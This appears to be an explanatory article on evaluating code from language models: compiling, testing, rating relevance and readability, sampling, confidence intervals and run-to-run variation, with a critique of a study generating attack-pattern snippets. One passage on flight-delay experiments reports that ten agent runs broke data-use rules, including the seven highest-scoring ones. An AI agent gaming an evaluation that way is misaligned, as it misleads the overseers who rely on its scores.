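# Evaluating Code Written by Language Models: Compilation, Tests, Relevance, Readability and the Lack of a Single Accepted Metric

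## What there is to judge in generated code

Code generation is the automatic production of source code from a specification, a statement of what the code should do or show. The specification can be a chat message, a bug report or a formal description in mathematical notation. In *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) include tasks such as turning a written requirement into a working script, completing a half-written template, restructuring old code without changing its behaviour, and writing tests. Large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and code, now do all of these. The people who receive the code still have to decide whether it is good enough to run, publish or build on.

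### From a specification to code

A language model produces code the way it produces prose, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model uses the specification and the code so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. The complete output for one prompt is called a generation.

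Sampling is the main reason why the same prompt can give different code. Suppose that, partway through a function, the model gives a probability of 60 percent to a token that starts a call to a built-in sum and 30 percent to one that starts a loop. Most generations will then use the built-in sum, but many will use a loop. Each choice becomes part of the input for the next step, so everything after it can differ too. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not offer this setting. In that work, three identical runs of GPT-5 each had a success rate close to 96 percent, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

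A model run at temperature zero should give identical text every time, but it usually doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions, so one user's output depends on how busy the server is. Engineers at Thinking Machines sent one model the same request for prose about a physicist 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with one token and 8 with another. When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer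 mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

Differences between programs generated from the same prompt can be trivial, or they can decide whether the code works. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of these differences in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*. They sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT five times and ran the resulting programs on the same tests. The problems included HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 hand-written Python problems. At the default temperature, about 48 percent of the HumanEval problems had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. For about 40 percent, one program passed every test and another passed none. Setting the temperature to zero reduced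 the variation but did not eliminate it.

A more recent example shows the harmless kind of variation. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), 50 runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 on one prompt at temperature zero produced six distinct files, which differed in variable names, spacing and the wording of comments. A judge comparing the files character by character would count six answers, but might well count only one after running them.

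### Snippets, functions, programs and changes to a project

How a judge can evaluate code depends partly on its size. A snippet is a short piece of code judged outside a full project. It may exist only to illustrate a point, and it may refer to a database or file that nobody has supplied. A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result, so a tester can call it with chosen inputs and check the results. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare models, still consist of functions or pieces of similar size (Szych and Schwerk, 2026, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*). A class is between a function and a program in size, and groups functions that share data. Class-level benchmarks include the interactions among those functions, according to *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026), but *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) finds that evaluations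 of newly written classes remain scarce.

A whole program has to start, find its settings and carry data from one part to the next, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Szych and Schwerk faced this problem when they had three models each build a program that reconstructs an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences, over 14 prompts and with no starting code. They could only have judged each program right or wrong from its final output, so they had the programs save intermediate results, which allowed seven separate tests.

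Code that changes an existing project must also work with files that other people wrote. Coding agents do much of this work. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model plus a harness, a program that controls what information reaches the model, what tools it may use and whether it continues working. OpenAI wrote of its Codex agent in January 2026 that a single request can lead to many rounds of model output and tool calls, and that the main product is often the code the agent writes or edits on the user's machine. When it is, the state of the project afterwards is a better thing to judge than the agent's closing message.

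Chance can also affect results more when tasks are longer. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issue reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, with unit tests to check each repair. Runs on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different repair strategies. Newer models still vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build and revise web applications, repeated its full evaluation three times for several commercial models. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were only 0.001 apart in the benchmark's ranking, so their order there doesn't show which is better.

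### Four questions to ask of the code

A judge can assess whether generated code of any size builds, passes tests, does what the specification asked, and is readable to a person.

The most basic requirement is that the code builds. A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. For languages such as Python, which need no separate compiling step, a syntax checker can reject such code instead. A stricter check is the unit test, a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and verifies the result. Somebody still has to compare the code with the specification to find out whether it does what was asked, including in cases that no test covers. Readability depends on names, layout, comments and structure, and it matters most to whoever must change the code later.

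A small invented example shows how the answers can differ. The specification reads: "Return the average value of all orders over £100. If there are none, return 0." A model produces this:

```python
def average_large_order(orders):
    large = [value for value in orders if value >= 100]
    if not large:
        return 0
    return sum(large) / len(large)
```

Python accepts the code, and any programmer can read it in a few seconds. The function also passes a tester's two unit tests, one in which orders of 50, 150 and 250 must give 200, and one in which orders of 20 and 30 must give 0. But it is still wrong, because "over £100" excludes an order of exactly £100 and `>=` includes it. For orders of 100 and 200, the function returns 150 instead of 200. A test with those two orders would expose the fault, but the tester has to think of it.

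Replacing `>=` with `>` makes the function do what was asked. Shortening every name to a single letter and putting the body on one line would keep it correct but make it hard for a colleague to follow. Deleting the colon after `if not large` from the version with clear names would make Python reject the file, so no test could run, although a programmer would see at once what the code was for and could fix it with one keystroke.

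Real programs can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Szych and Schwerk had each of their three models build the DNA program three times, then checked the nine results with SonarQube, a static analysis tool that inspects code for faults and bad style without running it. All nine received the top grade for security, reliability and maintainability, but only two ran without repairs. Even after Szych and Schwerk fixed the simple errors in the rest, no program passed more than five of the seven tests.

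The specification is partly to blame for one failure. The prompt asked for a similarity score "for each pair of species", and some programs compared a species with itself, which the test treats as an error although the prompt doesn't rule it out. When ten developers were asked which program they would rather work with, six chose one by Claude Opus 4 that had passed two tests, and four chose one by DeepSeek-V3 that had passed five. Ten people are too few to support conclusions about the two models, but preferring the less correct program makes sense if it is easier to repair.

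### Measuring by machine and rating by hand

Compilers and unit tests provide measurements. They should give the same result for the same file in the same environment, whoever runs them, and checking ten thousand files takes little more effort than checking ten. The results still depend on human choices, since people select the compiler version and write the tests. Relevance and readability ratings are individual judgments, and two careful raters can disagree about either. A relevance rating records whether the code does or shows what the specification requires, often as a yes or no. A readability rating is usually a score from 1 to 5.

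Rating is also slow, and willing raters are hard to find. Szych and Schwerk kept their questionnaire open for more than a month and advertised it in a developers' group, where the post got over 50,000 views, but only ten developers answered.

Researchers rely on human reviewers when no tests exist and writing them would be impractical. In a survey of code generation for less common and specialised programming languages, Joel, Wu and Fard (2024) give the example of models that write laboratory procedures. Expert chemists read these, since only they could tell whether a plan was scientifically sound and feasible. In other specialised fields, testing may require someone to build a hardware simulator or a controlled environment first.

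Code may also need rating by hand when its specification is written in prose, because prose can be interpreted in different ways and a program can pass every test without doing what the request intended. *RealBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write whole repositories, therefore reports test pass rates alongside human scores, from 0 to 4, for how well each repository matches the requirements and the intended design.

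Generated code also has qualities that don't affect its behaviour. One program may have helpful names and another misleading comments, but if both return identical results, tests can't distinguish them. Static analysis catches some of these differences, but Szych and Schwerk point out that its fixed rules miss badly chosen method names and misleading comments. They asked the developers in a questionnaire to rate their agreement with 14 statements, such as that the code would be easy to modify, on a five-point scale.

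### The attack-pattern study

All of these reasons apply to *From Theory to Practice* (Shahzad, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), referred to here as the attack-pattern study. Its specifications come from CAPEC, a public catalogue of 615 techniques for attacking computer systems, maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. Each entry has a name and a prose description, but about 40 percent have no code example and only some 3 percent have one in Python. Shahzad and colleagues set out to fill the gap by having language models write an example of every pattern in Java, Python and JavaScript.

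To give the model more to work with, the researchers attached to each attack pattern at least five related descriptions from MITRE's companion list of software weaknesses. Where MITRE linked fewer than five, they used a program that compares the meaning of texts to find the nearest matches. They then used a fixed prompt to request a concise snippet that embodies the main idea of the attack pattern, with a short explanation. For the entry "Embedding Scripts within Scripts", OpenAI's model GPT-4o produced a deliberately unsafe Python function that opens a file and executes its contents without checking where the file came from. A unit test could confirm that the function runs the file, but not that it illustrates the attack well. Some entries are also unsuited to the exercise, such as the one on bypassing physical locks, for which the study still includes code.

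Shahzad and colleagues generated five datasets with GPT-4o under the same conditions. They drew 30 random snippets per language from each dataset, 450 in total, and checked whether they compiled. Four doctoral students in computer science independently rated the 180 snippets from two of the datasets. They marked whether each snippet and its description were relevant to the attack pattern, and rated readability from 1 to 5. One of the four became a co-author after finishing the ratings. Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also generated datasets, but nobody rated those by hand. The researchers assumed the ratings would be similar because the code closely resembled GPT-4o's on an automatic similarity score.

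Shahzad and colleagues explain why they rated the code by hand. Unit tests and pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generations for a task passes all its tests, are helpful but often tied to specific contexts or tasks, and a universally accepted metric for every aspect of generated code is "still an open research area". The lack of such a metric is real but doesn't quite explain the choice, since developers of function benchmarks lack one too and still run tests. The more pressing difficulty was that a prose description of an attack comes with no tests, and the researchers wanted a clear illustration more than a working tool.

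The models in the study are now old. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and OpenAI will end developer access on January 14, 2027. The study's results therefore don't show what current models can do. The study is still useful as an example of method, because anyone who judges a newer model's code by hand must also decide how many snippets to draw, what counts as compiling, what to ask the raters and how to check that they agree.

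## Choosing how many snippets and how many generations to judge

A result such as "28 of 30 snippets compiled" is uncertain because it depends on which tasks (specifications for the model to answer) the judge picked and which generations the model happened to produce for each task. Adding tasks reduces both sources of uncertainty, while adding generations of the same tasks reduces only the second.

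### Tasks and generations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a model has a true success rate on each task, such as 70 percent of all possible generations. The variance of a single result is the variance of those rates across tasks plus the average variance among generations of the same task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise.

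One generation per task can't show whether a model consistently fails certain tasks or succeeds by chance on any of them. A model that always succeeds on half of all tasks and always fails on the rest would score around 50 percent on 30 tasks, and so would a model with an even chance on every task. Generating a second answer to each task would tell them apart, because the first model's results would repeat exactly, while the second model's would match only about half the time. The difference matters to users because trying again helps only with the second model.

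Which noise matters depends on which tasks the evaluation is meant to cover. If people care only about the tasks on the list, and the judge tests all of them, only prediction noise remains. Wang compares this to a driving test with published questions. Usually, though, people want to know how a model will do on other tasks too. The standard deviations in *EvoWeb* cover repeated runs on the same 32 web applications, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a different set of applications.

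Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At normal temperature, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right or always wrong on each question, and the data variance rises to 1/4. The total is 1/4 either way, but at normal temperature, averaging over more generations per question can remove most of the 1/6.

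Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent built on DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified issues at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero. The standard deviation between runs was about one percentage point in both cases.

### Drawing the sample

The simplest sound way to sample tasks is to give each one the same chance of selection. For example, a judge can use a random number generator to pick 30 entries from a numbered list, then record which ones were picked. Results for the first 30 entries, or for 30 that look interesting, may not apply to the rest.

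A random draw can still miss a small group. If a tenth of the 615 attack patterns had nothing to do with software, a sample of 30 would contain three on average, but roughly one sample in 25 would contain none. A stratified draw prevents this. The judge sorts the tasks into groups, draws at random from each, and weights each group's result by its share of the whole. Shahzad and colleagues in effect stratified by language, but not by type of attack. The catalogue doesn't mark which entries concern software, and the researchers suggest sorting the entries first in future work.

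Leaving out the weights can shift the score. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) simulated draws from SWE-bench Verified that gave each software project the same chance of selection, whatever its size. The unweighted average came out 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks.

The judge should fix the sample, and the rules for leaving anything out, before seeing any output. If 24 of 30 snippets compile and the judge then drops three of the six failures because their specifications were odd, the compile rate rises from 80 to 89 percent although the model is no better. Dropping odd specifications may well be reasonable, but the rule has to apply to the snippets that compiled too. The easiest safeguard is to read the specifications before the code.

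Some exclusions only come up later, for example when a run crashes, and then the report should give the count at each stage. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, who had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, made 116 runs in their first study. Of these, 113 delivered a program and 103 received a score. In their second study, all 312 runs received scores, but ten broke the rules on data use, including the seven with the highest scores. Leaving out those ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but hardly changed the gaps between the agents' averages. An audit covered every program, including those that raised no suspicion, and the published data include a reason for each verdict.

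### What a sample of 30 can show

A confidence interval expresses uncertainty as a range. Over many repeated samples, 95 percent intervals should contain the true rate 95 percent of the time. The textbook method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For a success rate p in a sample of n, the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The square root is the standard error, which Miller recommends printing beside every score.

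On small samples this formula can give absurd results. For 28 successes out of 30, the interval runs from 84 to 102 percent. For 30 out of 30, it has no width, which would mean that 30 snippets were enough to determine the success rate exactly.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulating models with known success rates. They generated 20,000 sets of results at each of four sizes from 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even at 100 questions, the textbook 95 percent interval contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, which redraws repeatedly from the observed results, also fell short of 95 percent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. They give no sample size above which the textbook formula is safe, and argue that the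 alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large samples.

The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate r for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of r, with the standard error computed from r instead of from p. Solving for r gives

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With n = 30, z²/n is 0.128, z²/2n is 0.064 and z²/4n² is 0.00107. For 24 successes, p is 0.8, so the centre is (0.8 + 0.064)/1.128 = 0.766. The distance to either end is 1.96 × √(0.00533 + 0.00107)/1.128 = 0.139. The interval therefore runs from 62.7 to 90.5 percent.

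| Successes out of 30 | Observed rate | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% |
| 28 | 93.3% | 84.4% to 102.3% | 78.7% to 98.2% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |

So even when all 30 snippets succeed, the true failure rate could still be one in nine. The Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, is nearly the same, at 88.8 to 99.9 percent. The three counts in the table are among the attack-pattern study's compile results, for JavaScript, Java and Python respectively. A difference of four successes between two samples of 30 could easily be due to chance.

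To plan a sample, the judge can rearrange the textbook formula, which gives about z²p(1 − p)/d² snippets for a margin of d on either side. With a margin of 5 points, that is 139 snippets if the true rate p is 90 percent and 385 if it is 50 percent. Nobody knows the true rate beforehand, so a cautious planner assumes 50 percent. Halving the margin requires four times as many snippets.

A finite set needs fewer snippets, because each one judged leaves fewer unknown. The corrected sample size is n/(1 + (n − 1)/N), where n is the uncorrected sample size and N is the size of the set. With N = 615, the 139 snippets fall to about 114 and the 385 to about 237. For a sample of 30, the same correction narrows the interval by only about 2 percent. The correction applies only to claims about one fixed set of snippets. Judging all 615 would show exactly how many of them compile, but not how many would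 compile if GPT-4o generated the set again.

Readability is measured as an average score instead of a yes-or-no rate, so its margin of error is about 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of snippets. If 30 snippets have scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the five-point scale, the margin is about 0.3 points.

### Several generations of the same task

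Five generations for each of 30 tasks make 150 snippets. These contain less information than 150 snippets from different tasks, because a model that fails a hard task once is likely to fail it again. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. If n is the total number of snippets and m the number per task, the sample gives about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent snippets. With ρ = 0.5, that is 150/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 50. The number ranges from 150 when generations for the same task are no more alike than those for different tasks (ρ = 0) to 30 when they always succeed or fail together (ρ = 1).

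Further generations per task soon add little. With ρ = 0.5, 30 tasks can never give more information than 60 independent snippets, however many times the model answers them. In Miller's true-or-false example, where ρ is 1/3, two generations per task cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. A judge who has time for 150 ratings and wants one model's average should therefore spread them over 150 tasks, if that many exist. A second generation on some of the tasks is still worthwhile because it is needed to estimate ρ.

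Of the 150 Java snippets checked in the attack-pattern study, 139 compiled. Shahzad and colleagues don't state whether the samples from the five datasets cover the same 30 attack patterns. If the patterns were nearly all different, the Wilson interval is about 87 to 96 percent. If they were the same, and the correlation between results for the same pattern (ρ) was 0.5, the 150 snippets give only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 82 to 97 percent.

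Different tasks can overlap in the same way when they come from the same source. Qiu measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems made by filling templates with new names and numbers. The standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points when 100 problems each came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates, with ten problems per template. The measured ρ was 0.74.

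Tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified overlapped much less, with a typical ρ of 0.037, but even that matters in groups of 20. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. The simple formula isn't exact when the pool of sources is small. On GSM-Symbolic, it underestimated the growth in the standard deviation by 13 to 21 percent, and corrections for the finite pool removed nearly all of the error.

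A judge who already has grouped results can compute a clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations within each group to the usual formula. Miller found that on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues warn that confidence intervals based on clustered errors are still too narrow when the sample is small, and recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

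### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If two models answer different tasks, the one with the easier tasks has an advantage. Giving both the same tasks removes that advantage and makes the comparison more precise.

Models A and B might both succeed on 17 of 30 tasks, with A alone succeeding on 7, B alone on 1, and neither on 5. A would then have 24 successes and B 18, a lead of 20 percentage points. If we use only these totals, the margin of error on the lead is about 23 points, so there may be no real difference between the models. If we use the difference on each task, the standard margin of error is about 17 points, and A appears to be ahead.

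Even that is slightly too confident. The models did equally well on 22 tasks, so only the other eight help rank them. If the models were equally good, each of those eight would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would turn up about 7 percent of the time. That is above the usual 5 percent threshold, so the 30 tasks are not quite enough to show that A is better. For small paired samples, Bowyer and colleagues again prefer a Bayesian method.

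Pairing works because models tend to do badly on the same tasks. The variance of the difference between two models' scores is the sum of the scores' variances minus twice their covariance, so it shrinks as the scores become more correlated. If the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

Wang calculated how much pairing and averaging over many generations help on HumanEval when comparing two models that each solve about half of the problems. Without either method, the models must be 11 points apart for the difference to be significant. Either method alone lowers this threshold to 8 points. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points, because pairing removes much of the data noise and averaging removes most of the prediction noise.

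Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually makes up the larger part of the total noise in paired comparisons. On a benchmark with a fixed number of tasks, extra generations therefore help more with ranking two similar models than with estimating one model's average score.

Wang also gives a rule of thumb for published scores based on one generation per task. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of a single model's score. At a score of 50 percent on 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points could be due to chance.

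Miller's planning formula gives similarly large numbers. If the difference between two models has a variance of 1/9 across tasks, detecting a 3-point lead four times out of five takes about 969 tasks, even with no prediction noise. With 198 tasks, the same variance across tasks and a prediction variance of 1/6 for each model, using ten generations per task instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8.

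### How much generations differ

Ouyang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's five programs for each problem partly by their output equivalence rate, the share of tests on which all five give the same output, right or wrong. The rate was zero for 76 percent of the problems from CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, and for 51 percent of those from APPS, which mixes interview, introductory and competition problems. Of the 76 recent code generation papers they read, only 21 percent took this variation between generations into account.

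Those results are for GPT-3.5, and some later models vary in less harmful ways. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code in each experiment, and every version was fully correct.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines the token probabilities behind this variation. Changing the hardware and batch size hardly moved probabilities near 0 or 1, but it moved those between 0.2 and 0.8 enough to affect the text. The effect was similar in size across models. Output should therefore vary less when a model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step, and when its answers are short.

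Agents still vary a lot between runs on long tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each, and the best and worst runs of a single combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. In one case, two runs at temperature zero had the same first 93 tokens and then diverged. One agent searched a single file and broke the program by putting its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the issue.

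An average solve rate doesn't show how consistently an agent solves the same issues. DeepSWE-preview, in its better harness, solved 34.4 percent of issues in a typical run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

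On the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's results were noisier still. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Runs of the same combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst averages. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

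Security results may also vary from one generation to the next. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of C++ code, has each model solve each task three times to check whether its rate of security faults is stable.

### A cosine similarity of 0.99

Shahzad and colleagues measured consistency differently, by feeding the snippets to CodeBERT, an older language model that converts a piece of code into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings, treated as arrows in space, point the same way, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. GPT-4o's five datasets scored above 0.99 against one another in Java and Python, and about 0.989 in JavaScript. They concluded that GPT-4o "consistently produces the same output under identical conditions". Because code from Llama and Claude scored almost as high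 against GPT-4o's, they assumed that GPT-4o's ratings apply to those models' code too.

The study's own figures undermine the first conclusion. GPT-4o's first two Java datasets score 0.9938 against each other, but the first scores 0.9936 against either of Claude's. If 0.9938 means "the same output", then Claude also produces GPT-4o's output, which is implausible for two separately trained models. Llama's two Java datasets score 0.9894 against each other and 0.9916 against GPT-4o's first, so by this measure Llama's output is closer to GPT-4o's than to its own. The same happens in Python and JavaScript.

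A high score also means little unless readers know what unrelated code would score, and the study gives no such baseline. *CONCORD* (2023), which introduces a method for training models to recognise similar code, gives one for CodeBERT. Its researchers took 10,000 real programs and made two altered copies of each, a clone that does the same thing in different code and a variant with a bug. On average, CodeBERT scored random pairs at 0.975, clones at 0.993 and buggy variants at 0.998. Scores therefore range from about 0.975 for unrelated code to 1 for identical code.

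Other code models, like CodeBERT, give high similarity scores to randomly paired programs. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) paired solutions to programming problems at random and measured their average similarity at every layer of three models. The averages ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 for StarEncoder, 0.84 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.74 to 0.97 for CodeLlama. Length also affected the scores, and languages whose programs differed more in length tended to score as less similar.

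This happens because these models' embeddings all point in much the same direction. Two arrows with coordinates (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, almost entirely because they share the 10. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1. Diera and colleagues apply this correction, called mean-centring, before comparing code.

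An earlier study, *Isotropy Matters* (Diera, Galke and Scherp, 2024), measured how evenly embeddings spread over the available directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. CodeBERT's code embeddings scored between 0.005 and 0.007. When the researchers used them to match descriptions to code without further training, the right snippet almost never came near the top of the list. Spreading the embeddings out mathematically improved the matching considerably, so they contain useful information that raw cosine similarity obscures.

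GPT-4o's Java snippets may still resemble one another more than unrelated code does, since their score of 0.9938 is well above the 0.975 baseline from *CONCORD*. But that baseline comes from other programs and doesn't transfer directly. The attack-pattern snippets are all short, commented examples of security faults written to one prompt, so even mismatched pairs among them would probably score above 0.975.

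The second inference, that ratings of GPT-4o's code carry over to Llama and Claude, is weaker still. In *CONCORD*, when CodeBERT was used to find the nearest match to each program, it picked the buggy variant 86 percent of the time and the working clone 12 percent. A model could therefore write code that scores 0.99 for similarity to GPT-4o's and yet fails to compile or doesn't do what the attack requires.

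### Better checks of consistency

Shahzad and colleagues could have computed a baseline from the embeddings they already had by comparing GPT-4o's code for each attack pattern in one dataset with its code for a different pattern in another. If these mismatched pairs had an average similarity of 0.993, the 0.9938 for matched pairs would show almost nothing. If they averaged 0.98, the matched score would show that the model generates similar code when given the same pattern again.

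*CodeBERTScore* (2023) proposes a similarity score for generated code and uses a ratio to test such scores. It divides the similarity of snippets that do the same thing by the similarity of snippets that do different things, so a useful score should give a ratio above 1. With the averages from *CONCORD*, raw CodeBERT cosine similarity gives a ratio of only about 1.02. A search test is easier to interpret. For each snippet in one dataset, a program finds the most similar snippet in another and records whether both belong to the same attack pattern. Guessing would succeed once in 615 tries.

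Even a good similarity score measures only the code's text, so the judge should also run the same tests on every generation and compare the outputs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. For the attack pattern about embedded scripts, a tester could place a harmless script in an isolated environment and check whether each generated function runs it. The prompt would have to specify the function's name and inputs so that the same test works on all five generations.

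The spread of scores across runs is also informative if the sample is large enough. In the attack-pattern study, between 26 and 29 of 30 Java snippets compiled in each dataset, but random draws of 30 would produce about that much variation even if all five datasets were equally good. A compiler can check all 615 snippets in every dataset with little effort, and any remaining differences between datasets would then come from the model. Llama's and Claude's datasets could be compiled in full too, since compiling doesn't require the labour of hand rating.

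Measuring relevance requires raters. They could judge two generations for each of the same 30 patterns and count how often the verdict differs between the two. To find out whether ratings of GPT-4o's code apply to other models, they could also rate Llama's and Claude's code for those patterns, without knowing which model wrote which snippet.

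## Checking whether the code compiles

The compile rate is the share of generated code samples that a stated compiler or syntax checker accepts in a stated environment. Acceptance means different things in different languages.

### What a compiler checks in each language

Java's compiler, javac, looks up every name and checks that every value has the right type. It therefore rejects a snippet that calls an undefined function, such as `sendAlert`, or uses a library missing from the judge's machine. Python's standard compile check only parses the file, checking that the text follows the language's grammar. It accepts both kinds of snippet, and the faults appear only when someone runs the code.

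JavaScript has no separate compile step, so the judge has to choose a substitute. Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, can check a file's syntax without running it. The judge can also run the snippet and see whether it crashes. This catches undefined names and missing libraries, but only on the lines that execute.

A parser can miss most of the errors a full compiler would catch. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that about 6 percent of the compile errors in generated TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, were syntax errors. The other 94 percent were type errors.

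In Python, some of these faults show up later as crashes. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) tested six models on 1,651 programming contest problems in five languages, with five generations per problem. When Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, wrote C++, 26 percent of its programs failed to compile and 3 percent of test runs crashed. Its Python programs failed the compile check 1 percent of the time, but 17 percent of their test runs crashed.

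### Decisions to record

The compiler's version matters because languages change. Java 17 rejects a method that stands outside any class, while Java 25 accepts it if the file also has a main method. Even studies from the same month can use different versions. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) and *COBOLAssist* (2026) both study COBOL, an old business language that banks still use, but the first used version 2.0.0 of the GnuCOBOL compiler and the second used version 3.2.0. Both state the version, so readers can tell that their compile rates may not be comparable.

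The judge should also list the installed libraries, so that readers can tell when a snippet fails because the judge's setup lacks a real library and when it rightly fails because the model made the library up.

Snippets often need wrapping before they will compile. A lone Java method needs a class around it, and a public class must be in a file of the same name. If a script saves every snippet as `Snippet.java`, javac will reject one that declares `public class LoginForm`, even if the code itself is good.

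The judge also needs a rule for warnings. A C compiler gives at most a warning for an unused variable, unless the judge sets it to treat warnings as errors, while the Go compiler always rejects code that contains one.

Some studies count a task as a success if any of several generations compiles. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), on translating C into Rust, does this over k runs. If each generation has an independent 70 percent chance of compiling, at least one of three will compile 97 percent of the time, so studies should state the number of attempts.

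The last decision is whether to allow small repairs. Szych and Schwerk had to make this choice because seven of their nine DNA programs did not run without them. A developer repaired the code by hand and recorded each error by type, because asking each model to fix its own mistakes would have meant giving every model different prompts. The developer was to fix whatever stopped a program from running, but to fix a mistake in the logic only if the error message made the solution obvious.

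The seven programs needed between one and five repairs each, 23 in total. Only two of the 23 repairs fixed syntax errors, each in a different program. Judging by these categories, a check that only parsed the files would have accepted seven of the nine programs, although only two ran without repairs. Reporting the rate both before and after repairs shows readers how much of it depends on the developer.

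### The compile counts in the attack-pattern study

Shahzad and colleagues checked 150 snippets per language, 30 from each of GPT-4o's five datasets.

| Language | Compiled, out of 150 | Range across samples of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 144 (96%) | 27 to 30 |
| Java | 139 (93%) | 26 to 29 |
| JavaScript | 129 (86%) | 24 to 27 |

They conclude that Python has the highest success rate, followed by Java and then JavaScript. But they don't name a compiler or version for any language, or describe the installed libraries or how they wrapped the snippets. The ranking may therefore depend as much on how they checked the code as on the code itself.

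If the Python check only parsed the files, Python had the easiest test. Java's was harder because examples of attacks on websites often use libraries that don't come with Java. If five of the 11 Java failures were due to missing libraries, Java's code would have done as well as Python's. The gap between the two languages is also small enough to be due to chance.

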